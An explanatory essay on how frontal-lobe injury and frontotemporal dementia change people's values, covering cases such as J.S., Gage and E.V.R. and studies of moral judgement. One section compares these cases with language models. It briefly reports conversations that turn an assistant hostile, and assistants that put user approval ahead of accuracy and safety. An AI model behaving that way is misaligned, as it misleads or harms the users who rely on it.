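# Value change after brain injury and dementia, and the moral traits people count as a person's core

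## What does it mean for brain damage to change a person's values?

Damage to the front of the brain can change what a person cares about and how they treat other people, while memory, language and measured intelligence stay largely intact. Neurologists call one severe form acquired sociopathy, in which someone who had behaved normally becomes callous or antisocial after brain damage. Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, a degenerative disease of the frontal and temporal lobes, causes a similar but slower change in its early years, when it affects conduct, empathy and judgement rather than memory. Families may feel that the patient is no longer the same person. Psychologists have tested what people mean by that, and philosophers disagree about whether the new values are the patient's own. These cases now also come up in arguments about whether AI systems have values at all, given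 that engineers can rewrite the values they appear to have.

One patient, known as J.S., was an electrical engineer in his fifties whom a relative described as quiet, rather withdrawn and never aggressive. In November 1996 he arrived in hospital confused and only partly conscious, with an injury to the right front of his head. A scan showed damage to both frontal lobes above the eyes and to part of the left temporal lobe. *Impaired social response reversal* (Blair and Cipolotti, 2000) reports that he then hit nurses, never voiced regret, and blamed his outbursts on other people's failings, such as being too slow. Once he kept pushing another patient around in her wheelchair while she screamed in terror.

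Eight months after the injury, his IQ was average, with scores of 98 and 92 on the two halves of the test, and his memory for words was better than most people's. He had lost some ability. A reading test estimated his earlier IQ at 123, and he failed several tests of planning and flexible thinking. But a modest loss like this does not usually make a quiet man violent.

Did J.S. still know that hitting a nurse is wrong? Had he stopped caring whether he hurt people, or did he still care but fail to hold back? If he had lost his concern for others, was he still the same person as the engineer his relative remembered?

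### Knowledge, judgement, motivation and control

Four capacities normally work together when someone refrains from hitting a nurse, and brain damage can weaken one while leaving another intact. Moral knowledge is what the person can say is wrong. Moral judgement is the verdict they reach on a particular case, such as a man who swings at a nurse and misses. Motivation is what they care about, including whether the nurse's pain matters to them. Control is the ability to act on what they care about, so that they don't hit the nurse even when angry.

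Knowledge of social norms often survives injury to the frontal lobes, though the evidence is weaker than one recent review suggests. Rouse, Binney and colleagues (2024), in *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*, review patients with damage confined to the cortex above the eyes and conclude that they still know social norms and conventions. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* points out that earlier claims of intact social knowledge rested on single cases or very small samples. J.S. was poor at spotting violations of social norms in stories, so he is not a clear example of a man who knew the rules and ignored them.

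Brain damage can impair a person's moral judgement even when they still know the moral norms. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, includes a study that compared 26 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. All three groups knew the moral norms and could judge impersonal cases. Only the patients with frontotemporal dementia had trouble with the kind of rapid judgement that emotion normally drives. Injury can have a related effect. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent*, report that their patients made errors in judgements about what someone had meant to do. Most people weigh intent heavily when they forgive an accident or condemn a failed attack.

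Philosophers disagree about whether people can lose moral motivation while keeping their moral beliefs. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies used acquired sociopathy to argue against motive internalism, the thesis that believing an act is wrong is enough to give a person at least some motivation not to do it. She argued that the thesis is either too weak to be interesting or false of these patients. Michael Cholbi replied that the patients may not believe the moral claims they make. He granted that they reason well about morality, but suggested that they may do so only hypothetically, for example by reasoning that if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), Roskies answered that someone with only if-then statements to reason from couldn't say whether selling people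 is wrong, whereas these patients can, and give the usual answer.

Cholbi's second argument was that someone who really held a moral belief would feel and act accordingly, and the patients do neither. Roskies thinks this either assumes internalism or describes how believers usually behave, in which case the patients are exceptions. She compares them to people who still remember their earlier lives after damage to the hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories. On her model, a person needs the damaged region to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them, and the injury disconnects moral thought from emotion and action.

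Her answer to the first argument seems right. The second depends on what belief is, but we can judge whether a patient's values have changed without settling that question. A value is a lasting disposition to care about something, shown in choices and feelings as well as in words. A patient who sincerely says that hitting is wrong, but has no inner resistance to doing it, has lost a value whether or not he still believes that hitting is wrong.

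Even so, "lost" may be too strong. Blair and Cipolotti recount experiments in which the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues showed similar patients pictures of disasters and mutilation while measuring their skin's sweat response, a sign of emotional arousal. The patients showed no response when they only looked at the pictures, but did respond when asked to describe them. They could still react in some form, but no longer did so without prompting.

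Control is the hardest of the four to isolate, partly because researchers use the word broadly. Rouse and colleagues use "social control" to cover inhibiting impulses, adapting when circumstances change, and making decisions based on what an action is worth. The last is closer to motivation than to self-restraint. Blair and Cipolotti compared J.S. with a second patient, C.L.A., who failed several of the same frontal tests but behaved normally towards others. These included the card-sorting test of flexible thinking and a test that requires people to suppress an obvious answer. J.S. had no trouble with tasks in which a previously rewarded choice stops being rewarded, although Rouse and colleagues treat poor performance on such tasks as typical of damage to the brain above the eyes. General weakness of self-control therefore does not explain J.S.'s violence, though two patients are too few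 to show much about anyone else.

### A new aim, a lost concern or a lost brake

"His values changed" can describe quite different events. Suppose a scrupulous accountant begins to shoplift. He may have acquired a new aim, such as collecting things that never interested him before. He may have lost a concern, so that he wants no more than he ever did but no longer cares about the shopkeeper's loss or his own good name. Or he may have lost self-control, so that he acts on an impulse he would once have dismissed and is ashamed afterward.

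The three men look alike on the shop's camera, but they behave differently before and after the theft. A man whose self-control is failing may ask his wife to do the shopping, because he still cares about not stealing and wants help. A man who no longer cares whether he steals has no reason to ask. Only the man with a new aim will go out of his way to steal, plan the theft, and persist when it becomes difficult. Losing self-control alone is hardly a change of values, since the man still holds his old values and is pained when he fails to live up to them.

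Clinical descriptions do not always distinguish a change in values from a loss of control. *A Scoping Review of Ethical and Legal Issues* (2023) describes patients with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia as understanding right and wrong but unable to act on moral norms, which is a loss of control. The case of J.S. can be read either way. His lack of remorse suggests that other people had ceased to matter to him. Blair and Cipolotti, however, trace his behaviour to a reduced ability to expect other people's anger and distress, an expectation that in healthy people suppresses the wrong act before it starts. Their explanation describes a loss of control, but control that depends on sensitivity to others is hard to distinguish from concern for them.

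Rouse and colleagues add a complication with the example of a grandparent who hugs a crying child. To do this well, the grandparent must recognise the child, understand what tears mean, and weigh the good of comforting a grandchild against the trouble that could come from hugging a stranger's child. A patient who hugs a stranger's child may have lost either the understanding or the ability to weigh these consequences. An observer would probably call the patient disinhibited in both cases, even though a patient who has lost only the understanding has no problem with restraint.

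### Being the same person and being alike

When a relative says "he is not the same person", "same" can mean either alike in qualities or one and the same individual. Two new bicycles from the same factory may be alike in every detail, but they are still two bicycles. After ten years, a new saddle, a coat of paint and some rust, one of them looks nothing like it did when new, though it is still the bicycle its owner bought. If it is stolen, the owner wants that particular bicycle back rather than another just like it.

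Philosophers distinguish similarity, or qualitative identity, which is being alike in one's traits, from numerical identity, which is being the same individual over time, however much changed. Phineas Gage, a railway foreman and the most famous patient whose character changed after a brain injury, was "no longer Gage" to people who knew him. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, observe that the standard reading of his case is nonetheless that one man lived through the accident and came out with a different character. On that reading, Gage remained numerically the same person although he was no longer similar to his earlier self.

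The two are not wholly independent, though. Beckmann and Butlin cite an influential view from the philosopher Derek Parfit that someone remains the same individual over time through the persistence of mental states, including memories, beliefs, desires and character. Someone who holds that view cannot dismiss a drastic change of character as mere dissimilarity, and has to ask how much continuity is enough for someone to remain the same individual. Gage kept a good deal of continuity, since he still had his memories from before the accident.

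### The parts of the brain involved and what damages them

The frontal lobes lie behind the forehead. Their lower middle part, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, is involved in emotion, social conduct and choice, and it overlaps the orbitofrontal cortex, which sits directly above the eyes. In *The neurobiology of moral sense*, Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues (2013) describe the ventromedial region's main roles as giving emotional and moral weight to social situations and anticipating how they will turn out. According to Rouse and colleagues, severe social disturbances follow damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes but not damage limited to the upper outer part, which supports planning and working memory.

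The temporal lobes run along the sides of the head, and their front tips are called the temporal poles. According to Rouse and colleagues, this front region, on both sides of the brain, stores general knowledge about what words, faces and actions mean, including social ones. The nearby amygdala shapes responses to threats and to other people's expressions. Bundles of nerve fibres connect these areas with the frontal lobes, so damage at either end can produce similar behaviour.

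Injury, disease and medical treatment can all change a person's values. Head injury is the classic cause. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* lists a good-humoured furrier who fell from a high window, stayed conscious, and became quarrelsome and deceitful. A stroke or a burst aneurysm can destroy the same tissue by cutting off its blood supply or flooding it with blood. Surgery has sometimes caused the change, as with a stockbroker on the same list who showed poor judgement and occasional rages after an operation on both sides of his brain. Tumours press on the tissue or invade it, and the patient E.V.R. changed after an operation to treat one. Degenerative disease kills nerve cells over years. Drugs can have an effect without destroying tissue. Some medicines for Parkinson's disease, which imitate the chemical messenger dopamine, cause compulsive gambling in a minority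 of patients. Electrical stimulation through implanted electrodes can also alter mood and drive, and doctors can turn it down or switch it off.

We can't tell from published cases how often brain damage changes a person's values. *The origins of evil* draws on a search of the medical literature that found 40 patients with antisocial behaviour and a brain lesion, but the reports explicitly stated that the lesion came first in only 17 of them. Six of the 17 had tumours and six had injuries. In the reports, the behaviour appeared an average of nine years after the lesion, which is long enough for other causes to contribute. Journals are also more likely to publish striking cases than cases in which a patient's character stays the same after a tumour.

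### Why anyone compares this with a language model

A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of stored numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they don't change during or between conversations.

Engineers and users can change a trained model's behaviour in several ways. Prompting changes it through the text the model receives, such as an instruction to answer in the voice of a pirate. This leaves the weights unchanged, so a new conversation without the instruction starts from the old behaviour. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which alters the weights, so the change persists in every later conversation. In activation steering, researchers add a chosen signal to the model's internal activity as it runs, meaning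 the numbers it computes afresh for each piece of text. This changes neither the input text nor the weights, and the effect ends when they stop adding the signal.

Each of these can shift a model's persona, meaning a stable, recognisable pattern of apparent beliefs, values and traits. Beckmann and Butlin describe conversations that turn a model from a helpful assistant into something hostile without changing its weights. They also report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the idea that the model itself is the individual we talk to, partly because its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit a single character. Some people go further and hold that a system that changes its outlook on instruction has no real goals. More narrowly, *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues that assistants under pressure from a user put approval ahead of accuracy and safety, and that they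 lack anything like the human prefrontal cortex, which holds a goal steady against distraction.

Human values can be altered too. J.S. injured his prefrontal cortex, and nobody concludes from this that he had never cared about other people. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) starts the comparison from an imagined artificial mind called Emma, whose developer erases any belief or goal that conflicts with its plans for her. The paper calls this brainwashing because much of it circumvents the way she normally forms beliefs. Philosophers use the term bypassing for changing a person's values without going through their own reasoning or judgement.

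A brain injury bypasses a person's reasoning in the same way that fine-tuning bypasses a model's. An instruction in a prompt does not clearly do this, because the model has to process what the words mean before they can affect it. A person who dropped every commitment when told to would also raise doubts that J.S. does not. The reply from human cases is therefore stronger if brain damage resembles fine-tuning than if it resembles a prompt.

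## How do conduct and moral judgement change after frontal-lobe injury?

### Phineas Gage and fewer than 200 words

On 13 September 1848, Phineas Gage, the 25-year-old foreman of a railway gang near Cavendish, Vermont, was packing blasting powder with an iron bar when the powder exploded and drove the bar through his head. The bar, three feet seven inches long, went in below his left cheekbone and came out through the top of his skull. He spoke within minutes, rode to his lodgings sitting up in an ox cart, and climbed the stairs with a little help.

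Most of what is known about Phineas Gage's mind after his accident comes from John Harlow, the country doctor who treated him. Ten weeks after the accident, Harlow described the wound and the recovery day by day in *Passage of an Iron Rod through the Head*. He noted that Gage's memory was as good as ever, but that he was "very childish" and judged money so poorly that he would not have taken $1,000 for a few pebbles he had picked up. Harlow held back his account of the mental changes for a later paper, which he did not deliver until 1868.

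Harlow, in *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, explained why the railway contractors who had thought Gage their best foreman refused to take him back. Gage had become fitful and foul-mouthed, showed little deference to other people, and resented advice that went against his wishes. He made plan after plan and dropped each one. Macmillan (2008), in *Phineas Gage*, notes that Harlow's summary of these changes is fewer than 200 words long, and counts only four primary sources for the whole case. Harlow also gave the year of Gage's death as 1861, but Gage died in 1860.

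Harlow's brief description makes Gage a poor example of a man who kept his intellect and lost his morals. Harlow called him a child in intellectual capacity and judged his mental faculties "decidedly impaired". Apart from the swearing and the lack of deference, little in the description concerns how Gage treated other people, and Harlow mentioned no theft, cruelty or violence. He did report that, according to Gage's mother, her son entertained his nephews and nieces with invented adventures and grew very fond of children, horses and dogs.

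Bigelow, the Harvard surgeon who wrote *Case of Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar*, kept Gage under observation in Boston for some weeks and saw him differently from Harlow. According to Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, Bigelow declared Gage fully restored in mind as well as body. Both doctors may have seen what they expected to see. Harlow leaned towards phrenology, which assigned each character trait its own patch of brain, while Bigelow rejected the idea that functions have fixed places in the brain. Macmillan suspects that "unimpaired" then meant only that a patient's muscles and senses worked.

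Gage's later life fits badly with the popular picture of a drunken bully who drifted around fairgrounds until he died. He did exhibit himself for a while, at Barnum's museum in New York and in other cities. He then worked for about eighteen months at a livery stable in New Hampshire and went to Chile, where he looked after horses and drove a six-horse stagecoach. Harlow says he spent nearly eight years there, but by Macmillan's corrected dates it was closer to five.

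Macmillan reconstructs Gage's working day as a driver from an old account of what seems to be the same route. A driver fed and harnessed the horses and was at the departure point by four in the morning. He loaded luggage, collected fares and dealt politely with the passengers, then drove a hundred miles of poor road in thirteen hours. A doctor who met Gage in South America reported no impairment of his mental faculties, although the doctor hadn't known him before the accident. In *More About Phineas Gage, especially after the accident*, Macmillan suggests that the changes Harlow described may have lasted only three or four years. He compares Gage to other patients who relearned social skills because someone or something structured their days.

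He offers this as speculation, and it should be treated that way. Years of coach driving are good evidence that Gage became reliable, and civil enough to keep a job, but weaker evidence that he got his old character back. A man who abandons every plan he makes might still do well in a job where the timetable and the needs of the horses determine what he does. In his last months, after epileptic fits began, Gage again moved from job to job and always found something that didn't suit him.

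Scientists have often repeated the legend. Schleim scored 25 journal articles that discuss Gage and found that 13 gave him the traits of a psychopath, such as lying or violence, while four mentioned that he had found work and led a fairly stable life. Only one considered an explanation other than brain damage, which was that people shunned him because he was disfigured. Schleim thinks photographs in which Gage looks presentable count against that idea, but points out that Gage had also had a severe infection, been in a coma and been refused his old job. No one examined Gage's brain after he died. One reconstruction from his skull puts the damage on both sides, and a later one puts it in the left frontal lobe, about where Harlow had placed it.

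### E.V.R. and the man who passed every test

Blair and Cipolotti call E.V.R. probably the best-documented patient of this kind. Before surgery, he kept the accounts of a home-building firm, and Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible at work and at home. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour from beneath his frontal lobes, which left his ventromedial prefrontal cortex damaged on both sides. He went bankrupt, and his wife and friends left him. Because his measured intelligence was superior, people who assessed him concluded that he was malingering. Eight years later, his behaviour had not improved.

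Earlier neurologists had called such patients "pseudopsychopathic", because they resembled psychopaths in their shallow feelings, lack of empathy and irresponsibility. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who described E.V.R. in 1985, preferred "acquired sociopathy". *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* explains that they wanted the term to distinguish E.V.R., who had learned acceptable behaviour and practised it for most of his life, from people who never learn it.

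In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether the patient had forgotten what he knew about social life. They asked him to think of ways to respond to an awkward situation, predict what each response would lead to, and work out how someone could reach a social goal. They also scored his reasoning about a moral dilemma. He did as well as the comparison subjects or better, even though he could not manage his own marriage or money.

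The laboratory tasks were easier for him because someone else had noticed the problem and put it into words, he had time to think, and his answers had no consequences for him. Damasio's own explanation is that real decisions depend on what he calls somatic markers, bodily signals left over from past experience that steer a person away from a bad option before they have reasoned about it. He and his colleagues tested this with packs of cards. Some packs paid large rewards but lost money overall, while others paid small rewards and came out ahead. Healthy players learned to prefer the packs with small rewards, and their skin began to show a stress response just before they reached for a losing pack. Patients like E.V.R. kept choosing the losing packs and did not show this stress response beforehand.

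E.V.R. is only one case, however, and behaving well in company takes more than knowing the rules. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 patients with damage to this region, nine with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group was worse than the volunteers at interpreting emotions expressed without words. A patient who can't see that his wife is upset may keep hurting her even though he sincerely agrees that husbands shouldn't hurt their wives.

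### People injured before they had learned the rules

E.V.R. had 35 years to learn how to behave before the injury. In 1999, Steven Anderson and his colleagues described two young adults who had damage to the front of the brain from infancy, before that learning began. A vehicle had run over one of them when she was 15 months old, and the researchers studied her at 20. The other was injured when he was three months old. Both had normal general intelligence and a long history of lying, stealing and irresponsible behaviour, for which they showed little guilt. Unlike E.V.R., they also did badly on the moral reasoning tests. They treated a moral dilemma mainly as a question of how to avoid punishment, as young children tend to.

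In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and his colleagues compared people who had suffered ventromedial damage while growing up with people who had suffered it as adults. They used simple stories in which someone could gain by breaking a moral rule or hurting another person. The early-injured group endorsed these selfish acts more often than comparison participants did, while the adult-injured group rejected them at a normal rate. This is the best evidence for the view that adults keep a moral education that infants with the same damage never get.

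*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) suggests why. Adults with a new injury have spent decades using an intact brain, and what they learned may survive in regions that the injury missed. The paper's patient, a 14-year-old boy called B.W., had no such earlier learning to draw on, because part of his left ventromedial cortex had formed abnormally before birth. His intelligence was average or better, and his parents were attentive. He scored 9 on a scale of callous and unemotional traits, while three of his siblings each scored 1. He stole constantly and without remorse. A day after his father restrained him, B.W. crept up behind his father and hit him on the head with a wrench, "without any emotion", according to his father.

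B.W.'s case is hard to interpret. His parents noticed nothing wrong with his conduct until he was six, when his stealing and rages seemed to them out of character. He had epilepsy, and surgeons who operated on him found abnormal cells in his left amygdala as well.

Injury in later childhood may have milder effects than earlier injury. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* (Bahia, Takada and colleagues, 2013) describes a Brazilian civil servant who was struck on the head by an iron bar at a sawmill when he was nine. He had been a polite boy and an excellent student, but became disobedient and quarrelsome. At 40 he punched his adolescent son in front of the boy's friends for little reason, and had suicidal thoughts afterwards. His IQ was 109 and he passed most of the tests that frontal damage usually disrupts. He felt guilty about what he did. Bahia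 and colleagues think he had learned most social rules before the accident, and they cite two patients injured at seven whose changes were also less severe than those of children injured earlier.

Reports of early damage are very rare, and the patients differ in the side and extent of their brain injuries and in their family backgrounds. It is therefore reasonable to guess that moral capacity rises smoothly with age at injury, but these cases don't establish it. The broad contrast between early and later injury still matters for any claim about changed values, because only people injured later, like E.V.R., can have had one set of values before the injury and another after it. Someone injured at three months had not yet developed a concern for others that he could lose.

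### Would you push the man off the bridge?

Adult patients mostly give normal answers to moral questions, as we would expect if they keep their moral knowledge. The exceptions come from a kind of dilemma that philosophers made famous. In one example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and the only way to stop it is to push a heavy stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people say they would not push the stranger.

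In 2007 Michael Koenigs and his colleagues gave 50 scenarios to six patients with ventromedial damage on both sides, 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 12 healthy people. Some scenarios raised no moral issue, some raised one without direct physical harm, and some asked about hurting a person with one's own hands. The ventromedial patients gave ordinary answers to most of them. But when a good case could be made for a personal harm, as in the footbridge dilemma, they were more likely than either comparison group to say they would go ahead. They rejected personal harm for selfish reasons, as the other groups did.

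Elisa Ciaramelli and her colleagues reported a similar result the same year with seven patients and 12 healthy volunteers. Their patients accepted personal harms more often and decided more quickly. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler, 2012) describes a later experiment that recorded sweat responses while people considered such dilemmas. Healthy people with stronger responses were less willing to approve the harm. Patients with ventromedial damage showed no such response before they approved it. Heinzelmann and colleagues infer that emotion causes at least some moral judgements. This is plausible, but a correlation in healthy people and a deficit in a few patients do not prove it.

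Liane Young and her colleagues studied how the patients judged failed attempts to harm someone. In a typical story, a woman puts what she believes is poison into a friend's coffee, but the powder turns out to be sugar and the friend is fine. The patients judged such attempts, including attempted murder, to be more permissible than comparison participants did. Young and her colleagues had predicted this because such patients have particular trouble responding emotionally to things they must infer or imagine, such as an intention, rather than things that actually happen. The same difficulty would explain their judgements about the footbridge case, because they can compare five deaths with one by counting but have to imagine the horror of pushing a man to his death.

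Koenigs and colleagues called their patients' answers "utilitarian", after the theory that people should always do whatever produces the most happiness overall. The philosophers Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel objected in 2008 that many of the scenarios did not set the greater good against a moral duty, so a "yes" to them was not evidence of utilitarian judgement. Koenigs and colleagues replied that the patients' answers still differed from other participants' when they analysed only the scenarios that posed this conflict.

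That reply defends the result but doesn't quite justify calling the patients utilitarian. A utilitarian counts everyone's good equally and would push the man because the five workmen matter to her, whereas a patient might give the same answer because pushing the man doesn't bother him. Young's findings don't fit the label well either, since a utilitarian has good reason to condemn attempted murder: people who try to poison their friends are likely to try again. To tell whether the patients care about everyone's welfare, researchers need to see what they do when helping someone else requires a sacrifice.

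### Sharing money, losing tempers

Ian Krajbich and his colleagues did this in 2009 with real money. Their six patients played games in which one player decides how much of a sum to share, or whether to repay a partner who has trusted them with some. The researchers described each person's choices with a standard economic model, in which a player's satisfaction depends on fairness as well as income:

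satisfaction = own money − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which oneself is ahead)

Only one of the two subtracted terms applies at a time. α measures envy, the discomfort of having less than someone else, and β measures guilt, the discomfort of having more. For example, a player can split $10 evenly or keep $8 and give $2. The even split is worth 5 to her because no one is ahead. If she keeps $8, she is $6 ahead. With a β of 0.6, the uneven split is worth 8 − (0.6 × 6), or 4.4, so she shares evenly. With a β of 0.2, it is worth 8 − (0.2 × 6), or 6.8, so she keeps the $8.

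The patients gave away less than the comparison players and repaid less of what others had entrusted to them. In the model, an unusually low sensitivity to guilt accounted for this. Their choices were no more erratic than anyone else's, and they had normal expectations about what other people would do, so ignorance of the norms is an unlikely explanation for their choosing to keep more.

Conduct outside the laboratory is harder to measure, and researchers mostly rely on relatives' reports. Joseph Barrash and his colleagues at the University of Iowa developed scales on which family members rate a patient's personality. Boes and colleagues list the traits that over 70 per cent of patients with damage on both sides had acquired, or that clearly distinguished them from patients with damage outside the frontal lobes. These include irritability, poor judgement, lack of insight, dulled emotion,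 social inappropriateness, and trouble with planning and persistence. Aggression, impulsivity and manipulativeness are on the scales but met neither standard. The typical patient is therefore more tactless, moody and aimless than malicious, and "sociopathy" is a misleading label for many patients.

A minority of people do become threatening after frontal-lobe injury. Jordan Grafman and his colleagues studied 279 American veterans with penetrating head wounds from the Vietnam War and 57 uninjured veterans. Relatives rated men with ventromedial damage as more aggressive than uninjured men and men with wounds elsewhere in the brain. The size of the wound made no difference. Most of the aggression was verbal confrontation rather than physical assault. The study is stronger evidence than a handful of striking cases because it was large and compared men who had fought in the same war, but relatives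 who live with an injured man may not be neutral judges.

*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* (Williams, Wood and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which the proportion of head-injury survivors who behaved aggressively ranged from 11 to 96 per cent across studies, partly because the studies defined aggression differently. In another study it describes, 60.7 per cent of 89 people with head injuries reported low emotional empathy, meaning that they seldom shared other people's feelings, compared with 31 per cent of matched healthy people. Low empathy was unrelated to the severity of the injury or to the cognitive abilities tested. These injuries were not confined to the frontal lobes, so the figures don't isolate the effect of frontal damage.

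### Why some patients hardly change

No one yet knows what proportion of people with ventromedial damage come to care less about others. Barrash's figure of 70 per cent refers to individual traits, some as mild as indecision, in patients whom researchers had reason to study. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* found only 85 cases of lasting antisocial change after non-degenerative damage in the literature up to 2018, which its authors thought surprisingly few given the literature's long history. They also cite patients with extensive damage to both frontal lobes who never became antisocial, and a few whose behaviour improved.

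The change can be mild. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) describes M.J., a man who was attacked when he was about 30 and fell onto railings, which damaged his ventromedial cortex on both sides. The researchers examined him 29 years later, after a new partner urged him to see a doctor. He had gone back to his demanding job and kept it, but he sometimes hugged strangers, seemed to have less empathy than before, lost his temper over very little, and could take more than half an hour to order from a menu.

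M.J. also did very well in a gambling game that required players to learn which of two colours was likelier to win and then bet on it. He won £114, while the 33 healthy players averaged about £14 and none of them beat him. He picked the winning colour no more often than they did, but his bets followed the real chance of winning more closely and depended less on his previous bet. Patients like E.V.R., by contrast, never learned to play the card packs. The games and the patients differ, but anyone who says that ventromedial damage ruins judgement has to account for both results.

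The side of the injury, combined with the patient's sex, might explain some of the variation. In four closely matched cases, a man with damage on the right and a woman with damage on the left became antisocial, while a man with damage on the left and a woman with damage on the right did not. The review of 85 cases fits this pattern, but it includes only four women with damage on one side, three on the left and one on the right, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. Damage well away from the ventromedial cortex, such as in the temporal lobes or the thalamus, has also produced similar conduct, and some researchers are now looking for the network that connects these places.

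How well a patient manages after the injury also depends on circumstances. The civil servant in Bahia's report kept his post because his bosses were tolerant and his family intervened. Gage had the routine of working with horses to a timetable. A patient with a tolerant spouse and a routine job may never come to a neurologist's attention, but may end up in the literature after losing both.

### Lost feeling, lost control, lost norms or changed values?

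Emotion is impaired in most of these patients, but some responses remain strong. They lose their tempers easily, and in a further experiment by Koenigs and the neuropsychologist Daniel Tranel they were more likely than other people to reject an insultingly small share of money, even though refusing left them with nothing. They still get angry when they are slighted, but they seem to lack a response to harm that they have to imagine or that would fall on someone else. This selective loss accounts for their judgements of the dilemmas and the failed poisoning, and for their weak sense of guilt in the money games.

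Poor self-control explains the outbursts better than it explains the choices in the games. Nobody provoked or hurried Krajbich's patients, so someone who wanted to share fairly but lacked self-control would have had little impulse to resist while deciding how to divide ten dollars. He might still have taken the larger sum on impulse, but then his choices should have looked more erratic than other people's, and the patients' choices did not.

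Another suggestion is that patients keep the norms they can recite but lose the implicit ones, which let most people sense what a situation calls for. This fits E.V.R., who could solve a social problem once someone had pointed it out, and the patients who misread emotions. It fits the results of the games less well, since those patients correctly anticipated what others would do. They may still have failed to feel that the expectation applied to them, but losing a norm in this sense is hard to distinguish from losing concern.

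The remaining interpretation is that the patients' values have changed. A patient who says the right things but feels little guilt and keeps more of the money has lost some, but not all, of his concern for other people. He still rejects selfish violence and gives some of the money away. Few adult patients appear to have gained a new aim, although a well-known exception is that some begin to collect things compulsively. For the most part they want what they wanted before, but other people's interests restrain them less.

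This is the most likely account of Krajbich's six patients, and a plausible one of E.V.R., but it cannot be true of everyone whose behaviour deteriorates after a frontal injury. The Brazilian civil servant told his doctors that after attacking a friend he avoided asking for forgiveness, because he might not be able to stop himself from attacking again if the friend rebuked him. He still cared, so he took precautions against his own behaviour, like the imagined accountant who has his wife do the shopping.

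## What does frontotemporal dementia do to a person's concerns and convictions?

Gage and E.V.R. changed after brain damage that happened in a single day, but behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia comes on so gradually that families may mistake it for something else. In *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia*, a doctor called Ana describes her partner Patrick, a gentle and respected physiotherapist who began to change when he was 53. He grew restless, talked endlessly and made jokes with a sexual undertone. He devoured ice cream, drank more and stopped looking after himself. Ana thought he was depressed, and eventually had to make him see a neurologist. He was not diagnosed until he was 55.

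### How doctors recognise the disease

Rascovsky, Hodges and colleagues (2011), in *Sensitivity of revised diagnostic criteria for the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia*, set out six features for diagnosing someone whose behaviour or thinking is steadily getting worse. Five are behavioural: disinhibition, apathy, loss of sympathy or empathy, repetitive or compulsive behaviour, and changes in eating, such as bingeing. The first four should appear early, usually within three years, but the changes in eating need not. The sixth is a pattern of test results in which planning is poor but memory and spatial skills are relatively spared. A patient with any three features has "possible" disease. For "probable" disease, the patient must also be coping less well with daily life, and a scan must show shrinkage or low activity in the frontal lobes or the front of the temporal lobes. A definite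 diagnosis requires evidence from brain tissue or a known mutation.

A patient can therefore receive a possible diagnosis for being tactless, listless and cold, without failing a memory test. Rascovsky and colleagues applied the new and old criteria to the records of 137 people whose brains had shown the disease after death. Of these, 86 per cent met the new criteria for possible disease, while 53 per cent met the 1998 criteria, which required all five core features. The doctors who rated the records knew the diagnosis, and the study couldn't show how many people without the disease would also meet the criteria. Urso, Giannoni‐Luza and colleagues (2026) write in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis of behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* that diagnosis is still difficult because symptoms overlap with those of other conditions.

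Across all 176 records, symptoms began at an average age of 58. Patients had their first assessment about three years later and died nearly eight years after onset. About 15 per cent also developed signs of motor neuron disease, which causes progressive weakness.

In *Symptoms of Frontotemporal Dementia Provide Insights into Orbitofrontal Cortex Function*, Viskontas, Possin and Miller attribute the first symptoms to early damage in the orbitofrontal cortex and the regions that work with it. Those regions include the inner surface of the frontal lobes, the striatum, which is involved in reward and habit, and the insula, a fold of cortex that helps people sense the state of their own bodies. William Seeley and colleagues reported in 2006 that the disease preferentially destroys von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells found mainly in the insula and the nearby cingulate cortex. Several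 different abnormal proteins can build up in the dying tissue, so the diagnosis covers a group of diseases that damage the same network.

Alzheimer's disease usually starts further back in the brain than frontotemporal dementia and affects memory first. Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005) note in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia* that people with Alzheimer's often keep their manners and can be good at hiding their lapses. The two diseases are still easy to confuse, and doctors had initially diagnosed Alzheimer's in about 15 per cent of Rascovsky's cases. Rankin and colleagues also cite a study in which seven of 12 patients with frontotemporal dementia had first seen a psychiatrist.

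### Why a slow disease is a different test

Researchers who attribute a change of character to a brain injury usually rely on the patient's normal personality beforehand and on the timing of the change. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* used both to select its cases and excluded patients with dementia. Timing is a weaker guide in frontotemporal dementia, which starts years before anyone recognises it. A patient may lose a job or a marriage in the meantime, and relatives looking for the first sign may reinterpret an old quarrel as a symptom. The damage also spreads, so a patient who makes crude remarks early on may be too apathetic to say much four years later.

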